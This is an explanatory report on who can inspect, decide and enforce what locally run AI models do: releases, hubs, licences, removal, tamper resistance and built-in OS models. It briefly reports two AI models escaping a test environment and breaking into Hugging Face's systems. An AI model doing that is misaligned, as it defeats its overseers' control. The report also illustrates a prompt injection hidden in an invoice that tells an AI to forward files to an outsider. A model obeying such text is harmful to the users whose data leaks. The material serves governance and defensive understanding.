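# Who can audit and govern what locally deployed AI systems are permitted to do

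## What is a locally deployed AI system, and where can it be controlled?

A local AI system is an AI model, together with the software around it, that runs on a device its user or the user's organisation holds, such as a phone, a laptop or an office machine. Most people first used AI models as a cloud service. When someone types a question into ChatGPT, the text goes to a data centre, where a model that OpenAI operates produces a reply. OpenAI receives the text and can refuse the request or close the account. If the model runs on that person's own laptop, no company has to handle the request. Someone still chose to publish the model, someone wrote the program that runs it, and someone decided which files it may open, but these are often different people or firms, and some of them lose all contact with the system once they have done their part.

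People run AI locally for privacy, to save money, to work offline, or to avoid depending on a provider. One argument for self-hosting in *AI Goes Off the Grid* (2025), a review of local AI and its governance, is that a lawyer who pastes a client's letter into a cloud service may leave a copy in the provider's logs and could even lose legal privilege over it. TWiT's *How to Run AI Models Locally on Your Mac* (2026) points out that a downloaded model costs nothing per request apart from electricity and works offline. In Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *On-Device LLMs in 2026*, the researchers Vikas Chandra and Raghuraman Krishnamoorthi add speed of response, since a round trip to a data centre takes hundreds of milliseconds. According to The Information's *Microsoft Debuts Nvidia-Powered PCs with On-Device AI, Following Apple’s Breakout Hit*, Microsoft pitched its October 2026 machines as a way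 to lower customers' AI costs. Buyers do have to pay for a more capable computer first, which offsets some of the saving.

In *Here's how anyone can easily use private, open weight models*, Lee (2026) wants independence from OpenAI and Anthropic and distrusts them with personal data. Lee recommends open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But Lee also tells readers they don't need an expensive computer, and the example shown is a chatbot in a web app. So a model can be open-weight and still run on somebody else's server. A model can also run locally but remain under a company's control, as with the local model in Windows, which Microsoft chooses and updates.

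### Weights, runtime, agent and tool

On disk, a model is mostly a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. The file does nothing until a program called the runtime loads it and performs inference, which means using the weights to produce a reply. The runtime converts the user's text into numbers, uses the weights to compute the next token (a word or a piece of one), and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Common runtimes include llama.cpp and Ollama.

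A model with a runtime takes in text and produces more text. To open a folder, it also needs an agent and tools. The agent is software that lets the model choose actions, and the tools are the programs or services that carry them out. The agent gives the model the user's request and a list of tools. When the model's output names a tool and supplies the details, such as which file to open, the agent calls that tool and returns the result to the model as text.

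These parts can come from different makers and run on different machines. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, tried out a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The weights were a single 17-gigabyte file, and a separate program, LM Studio, served as the runtime. The agent, Pi, opened files in a project folder on one computer and answered a question about the code in them, while the weights ran on another computer across a private network. Alibaba had published the weights under a permissive licence and was not otherwise involved.

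A model's file size determines whether it fits on a laptop. This model has 27 billion weights, which would fill 54 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Willison used a quantized copy, which stores the weights less precisely, at about five bits each on average, with some loss of quality. A sparse model uses only a fraction of its weights for each token, which reduces computation but not the model's size, because all the weights normally still have to fit in working memory.

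### What runs on phones and laptops in late 2026

Some models come with the operating system, such as Google's Gemini Nano, which was available on over 140 million devices by April 2026, according to Google. The newest version, Gemini Nano 4, derives from Gemma 4, a model whose weights anyone can download, so people get closely related models both as a fixed part of a phone and as a file they can use as they like. The two underlying files take up 4.2 and 5.9 gigabytes, Android Authority reported. In August, Keverenge (2026), in *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?*, counted seven phones on Google's list for Nano 4 and noted that Gemini Intelligence, the set of features around it, requires at least 12 gigabytes of memory. Google has since extended those features to more phones, including the Pixel 10 and a Motorola model, as Thirumalai (2026) announced in November in *Gemini Intelligence*.

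Apple's 2026 generation has two on-device models. One has 3 billion parameters. The other has 20 billion but activates only 1 to 4 billion at a time. The full set stays in flash storage, and the device copies the parameters that a given prompt needs into working memory. The larger model requires Apple's most capable chips. Windows has Phi Silica, which Microsoft plans to replace with Aion Instruct. In June 2026, Microsoft also announced Aion 1.0 Plan, which can call tools and so drive an agent entirely on the PC.

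People download other models themselves. An ordinary Mac can run a 9-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, which is a 6.6-gigabyte download in TWiT's walkthrough. More expensive machines can run much larger models. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that fits on a top MacBook Pro, whose memory limit stayed at 128 gigabytes throughout. The best model's score on one general index of ability rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. Those scores come from uncompressed copies on servers, and compression usually lowers them by one to three points, according to the article.

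The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model came out that August. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, noted that it had matched GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that OpenAI keeps on its own servers. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* ranked one other model in that size range slightly above it. Among open-weight models of all sizes, including many too large for any laptop, the best have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI.

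Local models still fall short mainly on speed. Willison got 15 to 30 tokens a second at home, compared with 74 to 184 from OpenAI's hosted models, and waited 21 minutes for one drawing on the default settings. Such delays are irritating in a chat but may not matter much for an agent that works through a folder unattended.

### One request, from the folder to the email

An office worker tells an agent on a laptop to read a folder of invoices and email a summary to the finance manager. By then, a developer has already decided to train a model and release its weights, and someone has decided to put them on the laptop. A runtime now loads the weights into memory.

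The agent passes the request to the model with a list of tools. The model first outputs a call to the file tool to list the contents of the folder. The operating system decides which files a program may open. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a coding agent that runs in the user's own session, which would give it roughly the same access as the user unless something restricts it. Windows can limit the files and networks available to such an agent and run its tool calls inside a container, a kind of sandbox. On the worker's laptop, somebody has granted access only to the invoice folder.

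The text of the invoices then goes into the model's input, next to the worker's instructions, which makes prompt injection possible. A supplier could add a line to an invoice, in white type on a white page, telling any AI system to forward the whole folder to an outside address, and the model might follow that instruction. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* advises readers to assume that this will happen.

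Next the model proposes an email with a recipient, a subject and a body. In a well-built system, a mediator checks the proposal before the email is sent. The mediator is ordinary software with fixed rules, such as allowing mail only to addresses inside the company. It allows the email, refuses it or asks the worker to confirm. Microsoft's principle is that model output should "recommend actions, not authorize them". A mediator of this kind would stop the supplier's trick, but it would not detect that the summary has the wrong total, or that the body of a permitted email contains bank details the finance manager should not see.

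Once the email goes out, its text leaves the laptop, even if the model runs locally. An agent may or may not keep a record of the rest of the session. Willison's agent saved a transcript of each session in a folder on the computer, where the owner can read, edit or delete it.

If the agent stays on the laptop but sends its prompts to a cloud model, the provider receives the invoices and can store them, screen the request and refuse it. If the model turns out to have a dangerous flaw, the provider can fix it for every customer at once or withdraw the model. The table compares this with two local versions of the same request.

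| | Cloud model | Model built into the operating system | Model the user downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the invoice text? | The provider, as well as the agent on the laptop | Software on the laptop | Software on the laptop |
| Who can refuse the request? | The provider, case by case | The platform vendor, through safeguards it ships in advance | Whoever sets up the runtime and agent; the user can retrain a model that refuses |
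| Who can keep a log? | The provider, and whoever controls the laptop | Whoever controls the laptop or wrote the app | Whoever controls the laptop or wrote the agent |
| Who can change the model? | The provider, for everyone | The platform vendor, by update | The user |
| Who can withdraw the model? | The provider | The platform vendor, on devices that take its updates | Nobody, for copies already on other people's disks |
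| Who grants the folder? | The user or administrator, through the operating system | The same | The same |
| Who sets the rules for the email? | Whoever configures the mediator | The same | The same |

Once a model is downloaded, the provider loses the power to withdraw it, and no one else gains that power. The ability to see prompts, keep logs and refuse requests passes from the provider to whoever controls the laptop. The bottom two rows are the same for cloud and local models. An agent using either kind of model can leak a folder, and the same laptop settings would stop it.

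A real product can fit more than one column. Apple sends harder requests to a server system called Private Cloud Compute, part of which runs in Google's cloud, and says that the system never stores user data or shares it with anyone, including Apple. By that account, Apple cannot see the prompts but can still replace the model. Apple's *What's new in AI & machine learning* introduces a programming interface that lets an app maker use the on-device model or a cloud model such as Claude or Gemini, and switch between them in the middle of a session. One app may therefore process an invoice on the device and send the next one to a data centre.

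### Four things to control, and three powers over each

The invoice request involves four things that can be controlled separately. Model release covers whether a developer makes the model's weights available, to whom, and on what terms. Model execution covers which model and version a device runs, and with which settings. Tool access covers the actions an agent may take, such as sending the email. Data access covers what the system may read and what it may keep afterwards, such as a searchable index of every invoice it has opened.

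A party may hold up to three powers over each of them: inspecting, deciding and enforcing. Inspecting means getting evidence of what a system can do or has done, and an audit uses only this power. Deciding means setting the rule, and enforcing means making the rule hold against someone who would rather break it. For example, a company that forbids staff to run downloaded models has made a decision about model execution. It relies on staff to comply voluntarily until it also blocks the programs, and it will not learn whether they complied unless it can inspect the laptops.

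Microsoft controls which version of Phi Silica, the model in Windows, runs on a user's device. It says the model runs entirely on the device and that prompts and responses stay there. According to Microsoft's *KB5079265*, the notice for one update to the model, Windows Update will download and install that update automatically. In late January 2027, Aion Instruct is due to replace Phi Silica. The new model has nearly 40% fewer parameters and accepts inputs nine times as long, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *微軟Windows本機AI將換新模型 參數減少近4成、輸入容量增至9倍* (2026). *Microsoft Aion Instruct* (Al-Joundi, 2026) explains how developers can prepare their apps for the switch. Microsoft can therefore replace the model used by an app that summarises invoices without seeing any of the invoices. The app's users see the summaries but do not choose the model, and they may learn of the replacement only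 when the summaries change.

### The parties and their devices

Eight kinds of party share these powers. A device's owner may be its user or, at work, the employer. Employers usually leave the settings to an administrator, who can install software, block it and set policy across many machines. The platform vendor makes the operating system. The app or agent maker writes the program that builds the prompts, offers the tools and often picks the model. A model developer trains the weights, and a model hub such as Hugging Face stores and distributes them. Outside researchers can download an open-weight model and test it as much as they like, but they cannot control anyone else's copy. A regulator can order firms to act or to produce evidence, within the limits of the law, but needs to know which firm to ask.

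One company often has several of these roles. Google develops Gemma, makes Android and worked with Apple on the models inside Apple's products. Who holds which powers also depends heavily on the device, and most cases fit one of three situations.

On a locked-down phone, the platform vendor has the most control. It chooses the built-in model and which phones get it, and it limits what any app can access. The owner can deny an app access to photos or contacts but cannot lift the vendor's restrictions. An invoice agent on such a phone can use only the files and actions that the operating system exposes to it.

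On a managed work laptop, the administrator is in charge. In Microsoft's design for Windows, the administrator can filter an agent's access to files and networks, require human confirmation for sensitive steps, and receive signals about which tools the agent used and what it opened. The worker who asked for the invoice summary may have no say in these controls. While the laptop is offline, the administrator cannot send it new policies or revocations, so it has to enforce the rules it already holds.

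An unmanaged PC can be the same hardware as a managed one, but only its owner controls it. Hunt (2026), in *As a relative AI novice, I set up free local AI*, had a model running on a Windows laptop in about five minutes. The owner chooses the model, the runtime and the agent, and decides whether to have a mediator. *AI Goes Off the Grid* stresses that outsiders can't see any retraining done after a model is downloaded. If the owner turns off the log, the invoice summary still goes out, and the only records anyone else holds may be the copies with the mail provider and the finance manager.

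## Who decides which models are released, and can a release be undone?

Several parties handle a model before an office worker downloads it to a laptop. The developer trains and tests it, decides to publish the weights and attaches a licence. A hub hosts the files. Someone, often unknown to the developer, compresses them to fit an ordinary machine, and someone else may retrain the result for another purpose. Any of them can decline to take part, but only the developer can keep the model off all laptops, and that control ends once an outsider has a copy.

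### The developer's decision

Before release, the developer can inspect the training data, the weights and all test results. Outsiders see only what the developer shows them and what the law requires it to disclose. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting models into three zones to decide how to release them. Concordia AI, an AI safety group, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open-weight models, produced the framework jointly. Under it, a developer may publish a green model's weights in full, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow model, and should not publish a red model unless a new assessment moves it out of that zone.

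The tests behind this sorting differ from those for a cloud service. A cloud provider can assess its system as customers will use it, with filters and monitoring in place. A developer who publishes weights has to assess what a capable stranger could turn them into, so Tse and colleagues want developers to tamper with their own models before release and measure the worst result. They also want developers to compare each model with what people can already get. If a new model only repeats what cheap and accessible tools can do, releasing it adds little risk, even if its abilities look alarming in isolation. Small increases in risk can still add up over many releases that each seemed acceptable.

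Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in August 2026, citing the risk of misuse. It first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then opened access through its own servers, and published the weights last. The company could have stopped at any point before it published the weights. The partners could object, but Z.AI decided whether to go ahead.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases to show what a developer loses by publishing a model's weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. When OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b later that year, it gave up the ability to withdraw the model in this way. People were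 soon downloading it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI has no reliable way to stop anyone using or sharing those copies.

### What a licence can and cannot enforce

A developer who publishes weights also chooses the licence terms. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence with no list of forbidden uses. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that a government can therefore run the model on isolated classified machines without negotiating a usage policy with OpenAI. Other developers do restrict use. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes the OpenRAIL licences, promoted by Hugging Face, which forbid uses such as predicting criminality. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that downloads on Hugging Face were shifting from unrestricted licences to ones with acceptable-use policies.

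These terms may not bind many people. Henderson and Lemley (2024) point out in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that a licence normally gives permission to use something the licensor owns. But courts may treat weights as purely functional and so outside copyright. The terms might still hold as a contract, but a contract binds only the people who entered into it. By that reasoning, the terms would not bind someone who copies the file from a colleague's disk.

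Henderson and Lemley also found that, by late 2024, no developer had tried to enforce its terms through penalties or a court order, though some accounts had been suspended. There had been obvious test cases, since people were using image models to make sexual pictures of real people without consent, which those models' terms prohibit. In San Francisco, the city attorney rather than a developer sued the operators of websites that misused open models this way.

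To enforce a licence against an anonymous user, a developer would have to detect a breach on a laptop it cannot monitor and identify the user before it could test the terms in court. A licence has more effect on people with something to lose. For example, a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect may read the terms and choose another model.

Even among companies, licence terms tend to be dropped as a model is passed on. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, audited 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the cases where a model went into an application, the application's makers had removed the restrictive clauses by relicensing it under permissive terms. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found a similar pattern when models were adapted into new ones. Google's Gemma licence barred sexually explicit uses and required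 anyone who passed the model on to include the agreement. In derivatives, it most often changed to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain neither condition. Relabelling a model doesn't cancel the original terms, if they were ever valid, but the next user has little reason to suspect they exist.

### What a hub can refuse

Hugging Face had no content policy for models when it first had to decide whether to take one down. In the summer of 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher retrained an existing open model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful section of the forum 4chan. He let the retrained model post there more than 30,000 times and uploaded it to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. As Gorwa and Veale recount, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, stepped in after three days and at first offered to keep the model online with more warnings and without its one-click demo. Staff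 then looked for a licence or an access gate that would confine the model to research, found none, and blocked it completely. According to *AI Goes Off the Grid*, the model remained available for download elsewhere.

Hubs now have more established tools, such as the gated download, where the uploader requires people to accept the terms and give contact details before they get the file. For Meta's LLaMA 2, Hugging Face admitted only people whose email addresses were on a list from Meta. But hubs did not normally verify these details, and Gorwa and Veale suggest that such a gate may be "friction theatre". Even a strict gate only controls downloads from that page. Meta had offered its original LLaMA only to researchers, and people trying to get round the restriction quickly put it on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central host that could remove it.

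A hub can also scan the model file, the uploader's description and, often, sample output. It can search descriptions for suspicious words, and Civitai, a hub for image models, has run uploaded pictures through Amazon's image-recognition service. The weights are much less informative, because a hub can't tell from the numbers what a model will do without running it, and a general-purpose model can do many things. Gorwa and Veale saw little evidence that software could take over serious analysis of models, of which Hugging Face hosts more than two million.

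A hub can make a model less visible or remove it. Hugging Face's content policy of April 2025, which the tracking site ConductAtlas captured again in August 2026, includes "unranking" as a milder step than removal. Hugging Face enforces the policy less strictly than it is written. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on the hub explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities, in breach of the policy.

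Hugging Face has the most control over Spaces, the feature that runs models on its own servers for visitors. The nonprofit AI Forensics tested nine of the most popular image-editing Spaces in June 2026, and seven undressed a woman in a picture on request, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. A July letter to Hugging Face, published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), cited the finding. The company can switch off a Space, as any cloud provider can, but it can't switch off copies of the model that visitors have downloaded.

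### Compression and derivatives

Anyone who has a model's published file can convert it to another format or compress it to fit on a laptop, then upload the result, all without asking the developer. That person can run the model and examine its weights but usually never sees the training data. Only the person uploading the new file, the hub hosting it, and anyone considering downloading it can still refuse.

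The developer's safety tests may not describe a compressed version of the model. Tse and colleagues list compression, retraining and merging with another model among the changes that a built-in safeguard has to survive, and they report that current safeguards typically fail across that range. A buyer who wants assurance about a compressed model would have to test that version.

Derivatives are altered versions of a released model, and some pass through several makers. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face go to models that people have altered in at least two successive rounds. Retraining can weaken a safeguard even when nobody intends it to. If the original developer publishes a fix for a flaw, it reaches a derivative only if the derivative's maintainer adopts it. Outsiders can read the description that comes with the file, but it may be wrong.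 Researchers can sometimes infer which base model a derivative descends from, though Tse and colleagues say that people can defeat such tracing with some effort.

### What removal achieves once copies exist

In May 2025, after pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced a ban on models designed to recreate real people. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, surveyed 221,304 items on the site and found that 33,804, about 15%, were flagged as tailored to a real person's likeness.

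Civitai gave uploaders a short notice period, which users spent organising an archive. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that volunteers re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model", so that a search for a celebrity would not find them. They also built a separate website that matched each copy to its original. 404 Media traced the copies using a list from Wagner and Cetinic that included every file's hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. A hub could use the same hashes to block exact copies, but compressing or retraining a model changes the file and therefore its hash.

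A year later *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) followed links to models shared on a 4chan board devoted to sexual images. Nearly all the sexually explicit models came through one archive site. Of the models on that site, 63% had been deleted at least once from the hub that first hosted them, yet people could still download them. This shows that removal often fails when a community wants to keep a model. The 63% can't be used as a survival rate for removed models in general, because the study counted only working links and the archive exists to preserve deleted files.

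Removal may still hinder everyone else considerably. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that 404 Media called Civitai's ban a "major blow" to the people making this material, even though some of the banned models stayed accessible. Someone who might once have come across a model while browsing now has to know that an archive exists and where to find it. This reduces casual use, which is probably the most a hub can achieve after a model is released.

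Gorwa and Veale argue that hubs could serve as regulatory access points. Most people get their models through a handful of companies, which a regulator can contact far more easily than it can inspect every laptop. Hugging Face also has some control over some of the runtimes that load these files. Gorwa and Veale think hubs need far more capacity to analyse models, some of it from outside, for the approach to be fair. They propose standard evidence packs that set out what a complainant should show about a model's potential for harm or its misuse elsewhere, along with ways for uploaders to appeal.

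One of Gorwa and Veale's cases shows why appeals matter. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that imitated China's leader, Xi Jinping, singing. Hugging Face relied on a clause in the licence of an underlying component that banned political activities, and later said that the rights holder had requested the removal. It thus took down what may have been satire under a licence term that the term's author might never have enforced in court. Gorwa and Veale propose that hubs enforce only licences from a pre-approved list. They also expect some users to leave for platforms with no oversight, and point to Shoggoth, a peer-to-peer hub designed to prevent moderation.

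### Safeguards inside the weights

People who hold a model's weights can remove the safeguards trained into it. Researchers working on tamper resistance try to make this slow and expensive, and Casper and colleagues think that is the most practical methods can achieve.

The most promising approach is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and there is nothing to recover later. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has sharply reduced what models know about topics related to biological weapons, in one case using less than 1% of the computing power that training took. They also cite a study in which filtering had no useful effect on gpt-oss. So far, filtering seems to work for whole technical fields but not for general dispositions, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests. It may also be a poor fit for computer security, where attackers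 and defenders need much the same knowledge.

Filtering training data is less effective when a model runs as an agent, because a tool can fetch the missing information from the web and place it in the prompt. Filtering also does not prevent harms that need no special knowledge, such as forwarding a folder of invoices to a stranger.

Methods that work on a finished model are weaker. Tse and colleagues report that attempts to make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge have tended to hide it rather than erase it. Developers could instead confine selected abilities to separate modules and leave those out of the release, but researchers have shown this newer method only at small scale. Claims of progress have been hard to compare because each team chose its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) introduced a common test and applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. In November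 2026 Tse and colleagues still listed tamper resistance among the central unsolved problems, so developers can't yet rely on it when deciding whether to release a model.

### The dispute over restricting releases

The argument for restriction is that if licences, hubs and built-in safeguards do little against a determined user, developers lose control of a model once they release it, so caution has to come before release. Restriction also has drawbacks, because some safety research needs direct access to weights, and people with confidential documents want models they can run at home. Brookings adds that anyone can examine an open system, while only the company's staff can see inside a closed one.

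Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes a different objection in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, that restriction may not reduce the risk at all. If governments restrict access without offering a governed alternative, such as subsidised use of a monitored cloud service, Gomes expects people to use AI through unofficial channels, countries without their own data centres to depend more on foreign providers, and demand to move to suppliers outside Western regulation. Activity that is now partly auditable would then become almost impossible to audit.

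Much of the evidence for this displacement concerns chips. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia processors between October 2024 and May 2025. This shows that buyers will evade controls on scarce hardware, but it is weak evidence about models. Weights are much easier to smuggle than processors because they can be copied for free. However, a person who can't get one model can often download another that is nearly as good, and so has less reason to break a rule.

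Gomes also cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This survey is at least about AI use, but the bans came from employers, public AI tools are largely cloud services, and the 69% includes leaders who only suspected use. The survey also cannot show whether a ban increased hidden use or only failed to end it. Gomes's third piece of evidence is the rapid growth of Hugging Face, which occurred while models were freely available and so does not test the effect of restriction.

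There is better evidence about models themselves. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. As Gomes predicts, a restriction had pushed a legitimate user to a model whose use the commercial providers could not monitor, although the switch also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company. The Civitai episode also fits this prediction, since the ban sent thousands of models to places where outsiders had more trouble recognising them.

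But in both cases people turned to weights that were already public, so neither case bears on the central dispute, which is whether to publish new weights at all. If a developer never publishes its weights and nobody steals them, nobody can re-upload them, and what matters is whether users can find a substitute. Withholding a model changes little if a rival has already published one as good. It could matter more if the model is well ahead of every open one, but perhaps not for long, since open models lag by four months on average. Displacement is therefore a strong objection to removing models late, or to one country acting alone, but a much weaker one to holding back weights that have no equal.

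### Where governments and developers stand

The US government has so far pressed closed models more than open ones. In 2024 a White House-backed report found no need to restrict open weights at that time, according to Fortune (2024). The report came from the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, and discussed options such as staged release and official review of licences. In June 2026 the administration asked OpenAI to initially limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first such request to an American company before a launch.

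A voluntary system of pre-release review followed in August. It covers only the most powerful closed models and excludes open ones for now, according to CNN's sources in Gold's *Open vs. closed*. The government did not plan to publish the framework. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggested that open models may have been left out because the government wants more American ones. As reported, the review covers closed models, which a provider could still withdraw after launch, but not open models, which no one could.

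American companies are divided over open models. Nvidia, Microsoft and others published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, asking Washington to avoid broad or premature restrictions. ComplexDiscovery counted 77 signatories. In July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) placed those two companies on the other side. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has denied that the company ever wanted open models banned, according to SmarterX's *Washington Is Close to Vetting AI Models Before Release*. OpenAI has also published open weights of its own.

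Z.AI's staged release suggests that at least one leading Chinese developer accepts some delay. Tse and colleagues report that China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn downloaders of the risks and specify prohibited uses. The European Union places legal duties on providers of the most capable models, including open ones.

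The US government is considering separate measures against Chinese open models. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the Commerce Department has weighed putting Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would in effect cut off American access without a licence. SiliconANGLE reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also raised the possibility of sanctions. Either measure could prevent American hubs and companies from getting the next version of Qwen.

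## Who decides which model runs on a device?

After a model is published, someone still has to choose it for a particular phone or laptop. Sometimes the user chooses by downloading a file, but more often a company chooses for millions of devices at once and can change that choice later. The model may come with the operating system, inside an app, or as a separate file that the user loads into an open runtime.

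### Models that come with the operating system

An app that uses a built-in model sends its prompts to a service in the operating system, which runs one shared model for every app. The app maker can't choose the model's version, but sharing the model saves a lot of space. In *Android On-Device AI*, Shehata (2026) compared several builds of one Android app and found that the smallest Gemini Nano integration added about 70 kilobytes to the download. The model itself took up 4.2 gigabytes elsewhere on the phone.

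Apple replaces its built-in model through routine operating system updates. Apple's *SystemLanguageModel* lists three versions so far: one for releases 26.0 to 26.3, one for 26.4 and one for 27.0. A developer asked Apple whether an app could stay on one version, so that an agent wouldn't perform worse after an update. In *For Model Control & Metadata*, an Apple engineer replied that this isn't currently possible and recommended running evaluations to catch any decline. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* advises developers to test their prompts on both the old and new models.

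Apple can also change what the model refuses. In February 2026 Apple adjusted the guardrails, the filters that flag sensitive content going into and out of the model, so that they would block harmless material less often. An app maker who had relied on the stricter filters may have got looser ones without changing the app. Users can put off a new model by not installing the system update, but then they also miss its security fixes. They have less protection against losing a feature, since Apple reserves the right to change, suspend or remove any part of Apple Intelligence at any time without notice.

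Google updates Gemini Nano in the background through AICore, the Android service that manages the model. Google's *About Android AICore* says that a phone keeps both the old and new versions for up to three days, so that it can switch back at once if the new one runs into an error. This safeguard would probably not help someone whose invoice summaries had merely become less accurate.

Different phones also run different versions of Nano. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* lists the Pixel 9 under the second version and the Pixel 10 under the third, and an app can check which one a phone has. The difference can matter. Shehata found that one of Google's experimental interfaces could run the third version but returned an error instead of the model's reply. Google gave developers a way to prepare for the fourth version. 9to5Google (2026) reported in April that code written for the downloadable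 Gemma 4 would work automatically on phones with Nano 4.

Some Android owners unlock the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, to install a different system or change the existing one. According to Android Authority's *Google confirms* (2025), Gemini Nano does not work on unlocked phones. Owners who take control of the operating system therefore lose the built-in model, though they can still run a downloaded copy of Gemma. On Windows, Microsoft picks the version of built-in models such as Phi Silica and installs it automatically.

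### Models inside apps

An app maker who wants a stable model can supply one. In June 2026 Apple introduced Core AI, a framework for running custom models on its devices, with tools for converting PyTorch models (MacRumors, *Apple Outlines Major AI and Developer Tool Updates*, 2026). The app maker then picks the version, tests it and decides when to replace it. New weights can arrive in an app update, or the app can download them separately, in which case its behaviour may change while its version number stays the same. Users can decline the app, but they usually can't replace its model.

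Customers may be unable to examine the model on their own devices, because developers often encrypt it, disguise its structure or run it in a protected part of the processor to stop rivals from copying it. These defences can also prevent researchers from finding out what the model does. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers on the security of models running on devices. About half of the proposed defences protected the developer's intellectual property, although only a quarter of the papers on attacks dealt with that problem. About a third of the attack papers concerned inputs designed to make a model go wrong, which no defence paper in the review addressed.

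### Files in an open runtime

With an open runtime such as llama.cpp, the user picks the model file, and nobody else can replace or repair it. An update to the runtime can still change how the same weights behave, for example by formatting prompts differently.

| | Built-in model | Model inside an app | File in an open runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the version? | Platform vendor | App maker | User, among models the runtime supports |
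| Who can block it? | Platform vendor; administrator on a managed device | Platform vendor, by refusing the app; administrator | Administrator; platform vendor only by blocking the runtime |
| Who can change it without notice? | Platform vendor | App maker | Nobody but the user, though the runtime's makers can change how it runs |
| Can the user refuse? | By leaving the feature unused or, on Apple devices, delaying a system update | By declining the app | Yes |

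### Code signing and app review

A platform vendor's first control over other people's software is code signing. Apple, for example, gives a developer a certificate that ties a cryptographic key to their identity. The developer signs the app with the key, and the device checks the signature. A valid signature shows who signed the app and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the app, or a model inside it, behaves well.

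Developers can distribute Mac apps outside Apple's store. To have such an app notarized, a developer uploads it to Apple, which scans it for malware and may issue a digital ticket. If Apple later revokes the ticket or the developer's certificate, the app may stop running on Macs. Apple can revoke a certificate at its sole discretion, including for a breach of any term of its developer agreement. A model's developer has no such power over published weights. A Mac owner can avoid depending on another developer's certificate by compiling the runtime llama.cpp from its source code.

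On iPhones and iPads, Apple allows general distribution only of apps it selects for its store, at its sole discretion. It has separate channels for testing and for apps made for particular organisations. Developers may not hide features from Apple during app review. After approval, an app may not download executable code. It may download interpreted code, such as scripts, only if the code does not change the app's main purpose or bypass the system's security.

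Apple's rule on downloaded code doesn't mention model weights. Weights are data, but new weights can change what an app does as much as new code can. A reviewer who approves an invoice app has examined the program and perhaps its current model, but the app maker may send a different model a month later. For apps in the Mac App Store, Apple also requires the original package to include all the files an app needs to run. Whether that covers a downloaded model depends on how Apple interprets the rule.

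When Apple introduced a rule on apps that share data with AI, it did not clarify whether "AI" included simple machine learning on the device, according to Cult of Mac. Apple can remove apps that break the rule from its store. It can also change its rules. On June 8, 2026, it published a new developer agreement and new review guidelines, according to AppleMagazine (2026). Developers who reject new terms lose access to Apple's software and services.

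### The terms for using a built-in model

An app maker who uses a built-in model accepts further conditions. Google's *ML Kit GenAI API Additional Terms of Service* (2025) prohibits apps that people under 18 are likely to use, so a homework helper for fifteen-year-olds could not run on Gemini Nano under these terms. Google also forbids app makers to use the model in clinical practice, develop competing models, extract the weights or try to bypass the safety features.

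Google can enforce some limits in software, without having to detect violations. It gives each app a quota of requests and blocks requests from apps that aren't in the foreground. An agent working through a folder of invoices would have to stop when the user switched to another app. Google also restricts which software packages can connect directly to AICore. It can change that list only through a full Android update, which makes the list harder to change quietly than the model.

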